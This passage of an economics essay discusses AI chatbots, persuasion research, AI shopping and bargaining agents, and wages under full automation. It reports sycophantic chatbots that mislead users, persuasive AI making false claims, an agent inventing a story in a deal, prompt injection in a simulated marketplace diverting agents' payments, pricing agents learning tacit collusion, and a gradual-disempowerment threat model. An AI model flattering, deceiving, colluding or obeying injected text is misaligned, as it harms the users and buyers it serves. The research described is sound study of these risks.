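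If people knowingly pay for praise, as they might pay for a massage, they are getting what they want from the market. But Cheng and colleagues' participants mistook the flattery for better advice, like the laboratory buyer whom a seller convinced that a $3 good was worth $10. Charging them for the chatbot would not correct that mistake. Flattery can also hurt someone who is not a customer, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

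### Wants that sellers make

Economists argued about whether sellers create wants long before chatbots existed. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that producers increasingly create the wants they satisfy, through advertising and people's urge to keep up with their neighbors, which he called the dependence effect. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. Finding him shirts makes sense if the demons come uninvited, but if he raised them himself and every shirt stirs them to greater efforts, he might do better to have fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that economists cannot justify more production by the wants it meets if production also creates those wants.

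Hayek replied in 1961 in a short article, "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'". He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, apart from basic ones such as food, shelter and sex. Nobody would long for novels if no one had written any, but it does not follow that novels are unimportant or that a reader's love of them is not her own. Hayek also denied that any producer can determine what people want. Each producer tries, but so do its competitors, and together they are only one influence on people's tastes.

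The first part of this reply is convincing against anyone who thinks that only inborn wants matter. But it does not distinguish a love of novels from a gambling habit, because people learn both from others. One test is whether a person would keep the want after learning where it came from. A reader who remembers that a teacher gave her a taste for novels will probably keep reading, but a user who learns that the chatbot praises everybody's business plan may stop caring about its praise.

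People already enjoyed approval, so OpenAI's update did not have to create a want for it. A second experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to Galbraith's demons, which create new wants. Participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. By the end, those with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 among those who had a neutral version. A product that makes its alternatives less satisfying increases demand for itself. The difference in satisfaction was small, and those with the flattering version did not spend measurably less time with others.

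### How far AI can change people's minds

The second part of Hayek's reply is a factual claim about the limits of persuasion, and AI gives reason to check it again. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, could persuade people of a position on British policy in a text conversation. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by 21.

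The AI's advantage apparently came from the amount of information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in messages more than five times as long as the debaters'. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Such evidence at first seems to favor Hayek, since it suggests that people respond to reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, AI was much less persuasive when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that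 standard, a want that comes from persuasion could still be a person's own.

But people seem to be bad at spotting false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think that it had lied. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes earlier research in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate. A seller that could use such a system could win buyers by making more plausible claims about its product instead of improving it.

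The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again five to ten months later. In that group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, AI's effect on a new gift was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fits Hayek's view that any one source competes with everything else a person hears.

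However, a chatbot that people consult every day could keep renewing its influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their support had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted support by 21 points. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the outside world.

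These results support Hayek's claim that no producer can simply determine what people want, but they don't settle whether that holds for shopping. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the secret version may have had few chances to influence them. But they ask about products when they are about to choose one and know little about the alternatives. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research suggesting that conversational AI can steer consumers' decisions without consumers reliably noticing, although a well-timed warning made people less compliant.

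Hayek's reply also assumed many producers who do not coordinate. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about losing that variety. Defenders of "nudges", which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, often say that every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus answers that nobody has to design the presentation, just as many old cities grew up without a planner. If people come to rely on a few AI systems to tell them what their options are, designed influences will replace scattered, unplanned ones. Koralus prefers AI that asks questions and helps people reason for themselves.

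A company that owns a chatbot could favor its own products in private conversations with users for years, and its rivals could not respond there as they can to a poster on the street. Users could still ask a friend or a rival chatbot for a second opinion, and Hayek's defense of learned wants depends on their continuing to do so.

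## AI agents that buy and sell for people

People can ask a rival chatbot for a second opinion, and they can also have it buy things for them. Its offers express what the user wants and, unlike a thumbs-up, cost the user money. The design version of the market argument relies on AI agents that trade this way, with people's own money.

### Programs that pay rent

Mark S. Miller, who co-wrote the Foresight Institute's proposal, worked on this idea decades before such agents existed. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that computer programs trade with one another in a system they called agoric, after the Greek agora, or marketplace. The owner of a machine charges programs for memory and processor time, each program passes its costs on to whoever it serves, and the person at the end of the chain pays.

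Suppose a program gets ten requests an hour for a figure that costs 2 cents to calculate. Keeping the figure in memory saves 20 cents an hour, so the program should store it only if the memory rents for less than that. When other programs need more memory, the rent rises and programs delete the least useful figures first, much as the toy maker was the first to give up tin. The memory is reallocated without a central scheduler needing any information about what the figures are for.

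Miller and Drexler also stated the market argument in nearly its present form. They expected markets to produce software systems that nobody could plan or understand, but thought "the shaping force of consumer choice" could still make those systems serve people. They called human society the most intelligent system then known. Society has no goals of its own, but it can achieve a huge range of goals that individuals set.

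They had one reason to expect software markets to work better than human ones. A well-designed operating system can make it impossible for one program to read or tamper with another, whereas a court can only punish a thief. A program can still deceive another into a bad deal, so they relied on reputation to guard against this. Because a cheat can easily take a new name, they advised looking for traders with good records rather than trying to avoid those with bad ones. A newcomer could post a cash bond.

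Few people built such systems. Miller and Drexler thought this was because, for small programs, the accounting and haggling took more work than they saved.

### A price for driving down a street

Transaction costs are the overheads of making a deal, including finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing the agreement. The economist Ronald Coase argued that without these costs, people could settle externalities by bargaining. Krier illustrates this with a delivery truck in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

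Suppose the truck's owner saves $6 by cutting through a street of 20 households, and the fumes do 50 cents of harm to each, or $10 in all. If the households have a right to clean air, the owner won't pay them $10 to save $6, so the truck goes around. If the owner has a right to use the street, the households can pay $8 for a detour, which leaves both sides $2 better off, and the truck goes around again. If the fumes did only $4 of harm in all, the truck would drive through under either rule.

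Now suppose negotiating with each household costs $1. Twenty negotiations cost $20, and nobody will spend that to gain $4. The truck operates however the law allows, even when another arrangement would be better for everyone.

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could nearly eliminate these costs. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would charge trucks a high price for diesel fumes. A truck's agent would pay or choose another route. A neighbor in labor could drive to the hospital for free, because the other residents' agents would know the residents want her to get there quickly. The hundred households in the smoky valley could make similar deals, without a government having to estimate the harm and set a tax.

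People can still hold out for absurd sums when AI agents make bargaining easy. For a building project that needs the neighbors' consent, Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the least they would accept, and that software then make the developer one offer, with the same payment to each homeowner. He argues that exaggerating would gain a homeowner nothing. This is true for most of them, but not for the one whose figure sets the price. If three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 and all must agree, each has to receive at least $30,000. If the third owner claims $40,000 and the developer still accepts, all three get $40,000. Krier also proposes taxing people on the sums they claim, which would make exaggeration expensive but would require an authority that can collect the tax.

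The law must also decide who starts with which right. Krier concedes that this affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash. Krier would therefore settle some questions, such as the character of a neighborhood, by a vote in which everyone has an equal say, and would give poor people vouchers to pay for agents. He leaves catastrophic risks to the state, since nobody can bargain with someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen.

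A reader of the essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful. When writing a job application took an evening, sending one showed that the applicant was interested. AI can now write hundreds of tailored applications, so employers learn less from each. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, likewise expect agents to lower the transaction costs of searching and contracting but also to cause congestion. When agents remove the effort that showed interest, a market may need to charge a fee instead.

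### Equal budgets and payment by results

Krier's agents would mostly bid with ordinary money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers giving agents a separate currency, with each user's agent receiving the same amount to spend on shared resources such as computing power. Feeding America did something similar with its shares. The idea of equal budgets comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged a division of goods fair if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own. Equal budgets pass this test when everyone faces the same prices, because anyone who preferred another person's purchases could have made them.

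In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two AI assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. The one that gives way receives some of the other's currency and can spend it on something its user wants more. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may get more out of the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other way to have their preferences taken into account.

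A separate currency for agents could also help contain a crash. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading apparently set off a market collapse faster than people could respond. Agents that trade in ordinary money could spread such a collapse to the rest of the economy, so one proposal is to control the exchange between the two currencies.

Klingefjord and Edelman doubt that a personal agent can get good terms from a large company. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, they argue that Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each. They propose an AI intermediary that groups customers, finds out what they hope to gain, and pays suppliers according to how much of it they deliver.

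Car repair customers, for example, rarely know whether they needed the work. A garage might agree to charge $500 if the car runs well for six months and $200 if it doesn't. A garage whose repairs last 90% of the time would average $470 a job, while one whose repairs last half the time would average $350. Airlines already have maintenance contracts in which payment depends on whether the aircraft can fly on schedule. Klingefjord and Edelman think AI could extend such contracts to benefits that are harder to measure, by interviewing people about how things turned out. They planned a first trial in which an intermediary would arrange social events for 200 people.

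A driver's rating of a garage after six months is better evidence than a rating on the day of the repair. But the intermediary has to measure how much good a supplier did, and suppliers will try to exploit that measure. The proposal mentions garages that bribe customers for good reviews, and a companion chatbot could use flattery in the same way. The institute's main safeguards are audits and competition among nonprofit intermediaries, so the customer's right to leave still matters, and customers need some way to notice bad service in order to use it.

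### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market with agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 agents represented customers and 300 represented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. A complete order was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and an incomplete one was worth nothing. If the average price was $10, an agent that paid $9 for a complete order gained $11 for its customer. An agent that paid $8 at a restaurant without the live music its customer wanted lost the customer $8.

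Being able to question businesses about what they offered helped the agents. When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible overall result for customers. When agents had to search, the leading commercial models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but not the extras.

But all the models favored the business that made the first offer, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. These agents agreed too soon, whereas language models in laboratory auctions had wasted gains by holding out too long. Taking the first offer does harm only when some offers are better than others. A restaurant can then gain more by replying faster than by improving its food, so profit and loss no longer reward the suppliers who serve people best.

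Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, the restaurant customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, and others warned that rival restaurants would cause food poisoning. The most aggressive used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in ordinary text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were easy to fool, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

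These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the differences among them suggest that developers can train agents to resist such tricks. The simulated customers also never came back, so nobody learned from a bad purchase. A real customer would notice that the restaurant had no music, but would be less likely to notice that her agent had ignored a cheaper one that did.

### Bargains that owners could not judge

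In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, then bargained for them with a budget of $100. The employees could not step in or approve deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods in person. Afterward, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

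The agents sometimes misread the people they served. One bought its owner a snowboard that closely matched his taste, but it lacked the information that he already had an identical one. Another made up a story about moving house while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog.

Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. For the same item, it got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price. It sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to haggle hard made no detectable difference.

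People could not tell that they had the weaker agent. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers worked for the company that makes both models, and a difference of a few dollars on used goods may not have mattered to them. Having a weaker agent would matter more when negotiating a salary or the price of a house.

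This is a problem for Krier's proposal, because he expects users to quickly identify and abandon disloyal agents. If users can't tell good terms from bad, an agent could favor a seller who pays its developer and still keep its customers. As a remedy, Miller and Drexler suggested in 1988 that reviewers pose as ordinary customers and sell their findings. A testing service could sell the same bike through several agents, as Anthropic did, and publish the prices they got.

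### Sellers that learn not to compete

Agents on the selling side may also learn to keep prices high. Suppose two neighboring gas stations buy fuel for $1.00 a liter and together sell 1,000 liters a day. Drivers go to the cheaper one, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $1.20, each earns $100 a day. A station that cuts its price to $1.19 takes every customer and earns $190 that day. But if its rival responds with a price war that brings both down to $1.02, each earns $10 a day. The station that cut its price gains $90 once, then earns $90 less than before on each day of the price war.

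A program that sets prices by trial and error to maximize long-run profit could learn this and stay at $1.20, without secret communication with the other program or instructions from either owner to do so. Fast repricing makes the arrangement more stable, because a station that cuts its price has hardly any time to profit if its rival matches the cut within a minute. Drivers can refuse to buy from either station, but they won't find cheaper fuel at the other.

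A 2024 study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, cited by Bansal and colleagues, found that language models setting prices in a simulated market could reach high prices without being told to collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a study of real gas stations in Germany, which found that where two stations competed, pricing software raised profit margins only if both had adopted it. This would be expected if the software had weakened competition, although margins alone cannot show how it did so. Buyers' agents could push prices down by comparing stations across a whole city, provided that some station there still competes.

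### Can an agent price its own work?

Agents can also be suppliers that bid against each other for jobs. Fradkin and Krishnan use a model of two agents to show why this could be valuable. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer. A cheap agent costs $1 a try and can do half of all tasks. A better one costs $3 and can do 80%, and their chances of success are independent. Always using the better agent nets an average of $5 a task (0.8 × $10 − $3), and always using the cheap one nets $4. Running both at once succeeds 90% of the time but costs $4, so it also nets $5.

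Suppose each agent can correctly predict whether it will succeed at a task, and bids only on tasks it can do. The cheap agent does half the tasks, and the better one does 80% of the rest. The average is 0.5 × $9 + 0.4 × $7, or $7.30. The extra $2.30 comes entirely from the agents' ability to predict their own success.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether real models have this knowledge. It gave six models 93 software repairs and asked each model to estimate its chance of success and how many tokens it would use. Tokens are the fragments of text that companies charge for.

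| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 81% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 77% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93% | 81% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 81% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66% | 80% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 75% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 22% |

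The last column shows how these errors affected simulated auctions, in which a model won a job if it bid less than a randomly drawn limit between $0 and $1. A model that failed paid a $2 penalty, so the lowest bid at which it would expect to break even was

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is its own estimate of its chance of success. Suppose the tokens cost 10 cents and the true chance is 80%. An accurate model bids 63 cents. One that puts its chance at 60% bids $1.50 and never wins. One that puts it at 93% bids 26 cents and wins about three-quarters of the time.

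Gemini's overconfidence was profitable because it could do most of these tasks. GPT-5.2 had the same success rate but earned less than a cent per task. With perfect foresight, it would have earned 39 cents. Telling the models about their records improved their predictions but not their average profit.

Fradkin and Krishnan then had the six models bid for 50 of the tasks, with a second model taking over if the first failed. This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions solved 24. But the market solved only 23 when they repeated it, and a setup in which another model assigned the work centrally solved 27. They concluded that the benefit of the first market came mainly from having different models available, not from the bidding.

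Krishnan got a similar result in a smaller test with 15 tasks, reported in Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*. The test compared three arrangements. In the first, a market, three models bid for each task, a judge marked the answer, and the winner's reputation changed based on the mark. In the second, one strong model did everything. In the third, a managing model split up the task, sent the parts to three workers, criticized their answers and revised them.

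| Arrangement | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market of models | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One strong model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Manager with workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market scored highest on reasoning, with 7.1 against 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the manager, but much of that lead came from one probability problem that only the market solved. The single model did best on coding, where it helped to have one model handle the whole design. In 4 of 15 coding runs, the market never filled the job. There were too few tasks to conclude much from the tie in quality. The manager's cost is stronger evidence, but the market seems to have gained most from sending failed tasks to a different model, and a cheaper manager could do that too.

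### What copies of one model know

Hayek argued for markets because each person knows things that others do not. If a thousand agents are copies of one model, they start out knowing the same things. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) adds that software lets agents perfectly share what they learn. In Hayek's example, tin users needed a price because nobody could collect everything they knew, but a company could combine its agents' memories.

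Fradkin and Krishnan reply that an agent combines a model with tools, stored records and instructions from whoever runs it. Even its developer cannot fully predict which tasks it will manage or what they will cost. Krishnan adds that copies become different as they work, because each one writes different memories and looks up different things. He expects the differences to increase once models can keep learning from experience. So far, though, agents estimate their own abilities so poorly that their bids reveal only a small part of these differences.

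The information agents get from their users supports Hayek better. Two copies of Claude may be identical until one is told that its user would accept $40 for a bike and the other that its user would pay $70. Those facts come from the two people, who would have more to add as their circumstances changed. An agent that had asked one more question might have been told about the snowboard.

However, this knowledge is scattered for a different reason than the one Hayek gave. He thought that people could not pass on most of what they know, but a company that runs both agents could read both limits instantly. It could then suggest $55 and save everyone the haggling, or charge the buyer $69 and keep most of the difference. Agents' knowledge stays private only if their users demand it or the law requires it. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that answer to their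 users rather than to a platform. It calls for public access to computing power and independent models, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

Using different models would also help with mistakes and hidden loyalties. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) analyzes a market in which every model is somewhat misaligned, but some weighted average of their aims comes close to what the user wants. Under certain conditions, a user who consults several of them can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. For instance, a shopper who asks both an agent that favors Amazon and one that favors Walmart might notice the bias. Consulting more models does not help if they all share the same bias, such as always taking the first offer.

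## An economy that no longer needs human workers

A skilled bargaining agent is little help to someone who has nothing to spend. Most adults get their money by working, and employers pay them because they need the work done. This mutual need is the last of the six features of price feedback. Bengal's laborers starved when their work no longer earned them enough rice, but farmers still needed them for the next harvest. If AI could do every job more cheaply, employers might never need human workers again.

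### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI system suddenly seizes power, as one does in many accounts of AI catastrophe. Their argument has roughly five steps.

1. The economy has served people largely because it needed them. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages, and their spending guides what firms produce.
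2. AI becomes able to do most jobs for less. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to rivals that automate, so even reluctant managers follow.
3. Money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI systems.
4. Firms and AI systems do more of the buying, and producers make more of what those buyers order, such as chips and electricity.
5. People lose influence over governments and culture too, as AI takes over the work that gave them a say there. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse.

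Suppose households now spend $70 of every $100 in the economy. If they keep spending $70 while automated firms' spending grows from $30 to $630, the households' share falls to 10%. Prices would still work as Hayek described, but automated firms would do most of the buying, and scarce copper would go to their data centers for the same reason that rice in Bengal went to people with money. Households may be no poorer at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss of influence from an absolute one, in which AI outbids people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

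An economist might object to the fourth step that firms belong to shareholders, who are people, and buy chips in order to pay those shareholders later. Prices would then still reflect human wants, though mainly the owners'. This objection holds as long as the firms do pay. Suppose two automated firms each earn 10% a year on their assets, and one pays half of its earnings to shareholders while the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the first has grown about 11-fold and the second 117-fold. If managers, human or AI, can keep putting shareholders off, the firms that do the least for people will end up doing most of the buying. Korinek and Lockwood design taxes for this possibility in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, where they describe a stage at which AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that "bypass human consumption entirely".

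*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Progress might be interrupted because AI companies now depend on paying customers. If most customers lost their incomes, investors might stop funding new data centers, and automation could stall at a point where people were poorer but employers still needed many of them.

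### Gains from trade on a starvation wage

Andreessen responds that comparative advantage, the gain from specializing, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The Foresight Institute chapter uses the same principle to argue that advanced AIs may still want to trade with people.

The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. Suppose a person can sew 2 shirts or check 1 set of accounts in a day, while a machine running AI can sew 10 shirts or check 100 sets of accounts. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 sets of accounts for every shirt it sews, while the person gives up only half a set. The person should therefore sew, sell the shirts and pay for the accounts.

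How much the person earns depends on what it costs to run a machine. If some machines also sew, nobody will pay more for a shirt than a tenth of a machine's daily running cost. Suppose also that the land and energy one machine uses in a day could instead produce a day's food for two people.

| | Machines scarce | Machines plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy for one machine | $20 | $50 |
| Full daily cost of one machine | $500 | $50 |
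| Price of a shirt | $50 | $5 |
| Daily wage, from two shirts | $100 | $10 |
| Sets of accounts the wage buys | 20 | 20 |
| A day's food for one person | $10 | $25 |

In the second column, machines have become almost free to build, and their owners have bid up the price of land and energy. The person still gains from trade, because their wage buys 20 sets of accounts and they could have checked only one themselves. But the wage buys less than half of the food they need for a day. A fall in the price of land would not help, because once land and energy make up the machine's whole cost, the wage is a fifth of that cost and a day's food is half of it, whatever the price.

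Employment could be high in both columns, so Andreessen's sentence might be true. More generally, Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trading, which is compatible with any wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

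Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* defends a more careful version of the reply, arguing that people could keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centers may use. Such a limit would keep the economy in the first column, where the wage pays for ten days' food. But a chip shortage lasts only until manufacturers build enough chips, and a restriction lasts only while a government enforces it, so this version relies on politics as well as comparative advantage.

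### What models of full automation predict

For most of history, land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. In a lecture transcribed as *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek explains that the Industrial Revolution reversed this and that AI may reverse it again.

Barnett shows how with a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵃ · *K*ᵇ · *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

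Here *L* is labor, *K* is machinery and buildings, *W* is land and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *aY*/*L*. An AI system that can do any job counts as labor. If *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labor by 100 while nothing else changes, wages fall by 84%. If machinery and buildings also grow 100-fold, so that only land is scarce, wages fall by 37%. *A* would have to rise by almost 60% to make up for that.

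Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years because AI can also do research, but not forever, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors could ask for more. If AI can replace the workers who die, wages can keep falling toward the cost of the energy that the AI uses. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Even then, people could still live well on other income.

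Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful result. In the simplest case, where AI can do all work and does at least some of each kind, output is

*Y* = *A* · (*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the computing power of all the machines, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker's wage is the value of the computing power that the worker saves. As *Q* grows, the wage stays put and labor's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), approaches zero. If the machines have 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace everybody, workers get 1% of the income.

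Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. If the AI economy had been paying them less than that, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so it must have been paying them at least as much. Individuals can still lose, because their pay may drop suddenly if AI learns the last task that only people in their occupation could do.

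The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone without AI would need farmland, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo argues that even then, wages and land rents together would rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". This is true of people as a group, but a tenant who owns no land receives none of the rent. Restrepo also expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, which would help tenants if supply grew faster than demand from data centers.

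Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, add that the proof compares full automation with none. Today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. The reply also mentions materials that labor cannot make, such as rare earth minerals.

Some jobs may survive because a human's involvement is part of what the customer is buying. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas called these jobs the relational sector. Restrepo doubts that they are beyond AI's reach, asking whether parents would refuse a sick child far better medical care because it lacked "the human touch". Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sports, where fans care about human struggle and achievement. I find sports a convincing example of relational work, more so than medicine. But even an irreplaceable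 violinist needs an audience that can afford tickets, so relational jobs depend on somebody having income from another source.

Employment data cannot test these models yet, because AI has automated only parts of most jobs, and early studies have found different effects. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours by 2024. Both results could be right if employers hire fewer beginners before changing anything for existing staff.

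### Living on what machines earn

People can have money without earning wages. Retired people live on pensions and savings, and shops sell to them just as they do to anyone else. If everyone owned enough shares in AI companies, everyone could live without wages too, and prices would still reflect what people want.

Ownership is far too uneven for that now. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no stock in 2022. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their homes. A home would not protect them much if land became scarce, because most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, or more.

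Trammell and Patel argue that inequality from owning capital used to correct itself. A carpenter with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and each carpenter earned more. Once robots can use the hammers without carpenters, that correction stops, and capital's share of income rises toward 100%.

People might then grow richer while their share of all wealth shrinks. Suppose ordinary people's pension funds own half of all wealth and a few large investors own the other half. The funds grow by 3% a year, while the investors' wealth grows by 5% because they spend less and have access to better investments. After a century, the funds are worth 19 times as much, but their share of all wealth has fallen from a half to about an eighth. They can buy far more of anything that machines can make, but if the price of land has risen in line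 with total wealth, they can afford only about a quarter as much land as before.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the discussion mixes several separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. The rate of wear can greatly change the result. If a robot earns 20% of its price each year but loses 15% of its value to wear, its owner gains only 5% of that price.

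Korinek and Lockwood work out which taxes could still raise money. Governments in rich countries now rely mainly on taxing labor, which would bring in almost nothing if labor's share of income approached zero. While people remain the main consumers, a government could tax what they buy. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys $80 of goods whether it came from wages or shares, so the tax reaches shareholders too. It would not reach an AI company that reinvested everything and sold little to people. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI capital itself. In a simple version of their model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. If AI capital were worth $100 trillion, a 4% tax would fund $500 a year for each of 8 billion people. Capital that would otherwise grow by 10% a year would still grow by 6% after the tax, and in 40 years the payment would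 be about ten times as large.

A country without AI companies would have less to tax. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, finds that in some countries the tax base erodes as ownership of capital gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on domestic residents cannot reach it. Korinek and Lockwood discuss preparing through sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of a whole population, and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give everyone a stake in AI companies.

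Andreessen accepts that markets can pay for a welfare system but opposes a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". His position therefore depends on wages holding up, which comparative advantage cannot guarantee. But his worry about dependence on the state is reasonable and applies to some degree to all transfers.

### Oil money and the need for citizens

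Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget shortfall, vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. But Alaskans could vote, and two years later they elected a governor who had promised larger payments.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would keep their influence. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. One funded by taxes from AI companies might resemble a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or another natural resource and needs little from its citizens.

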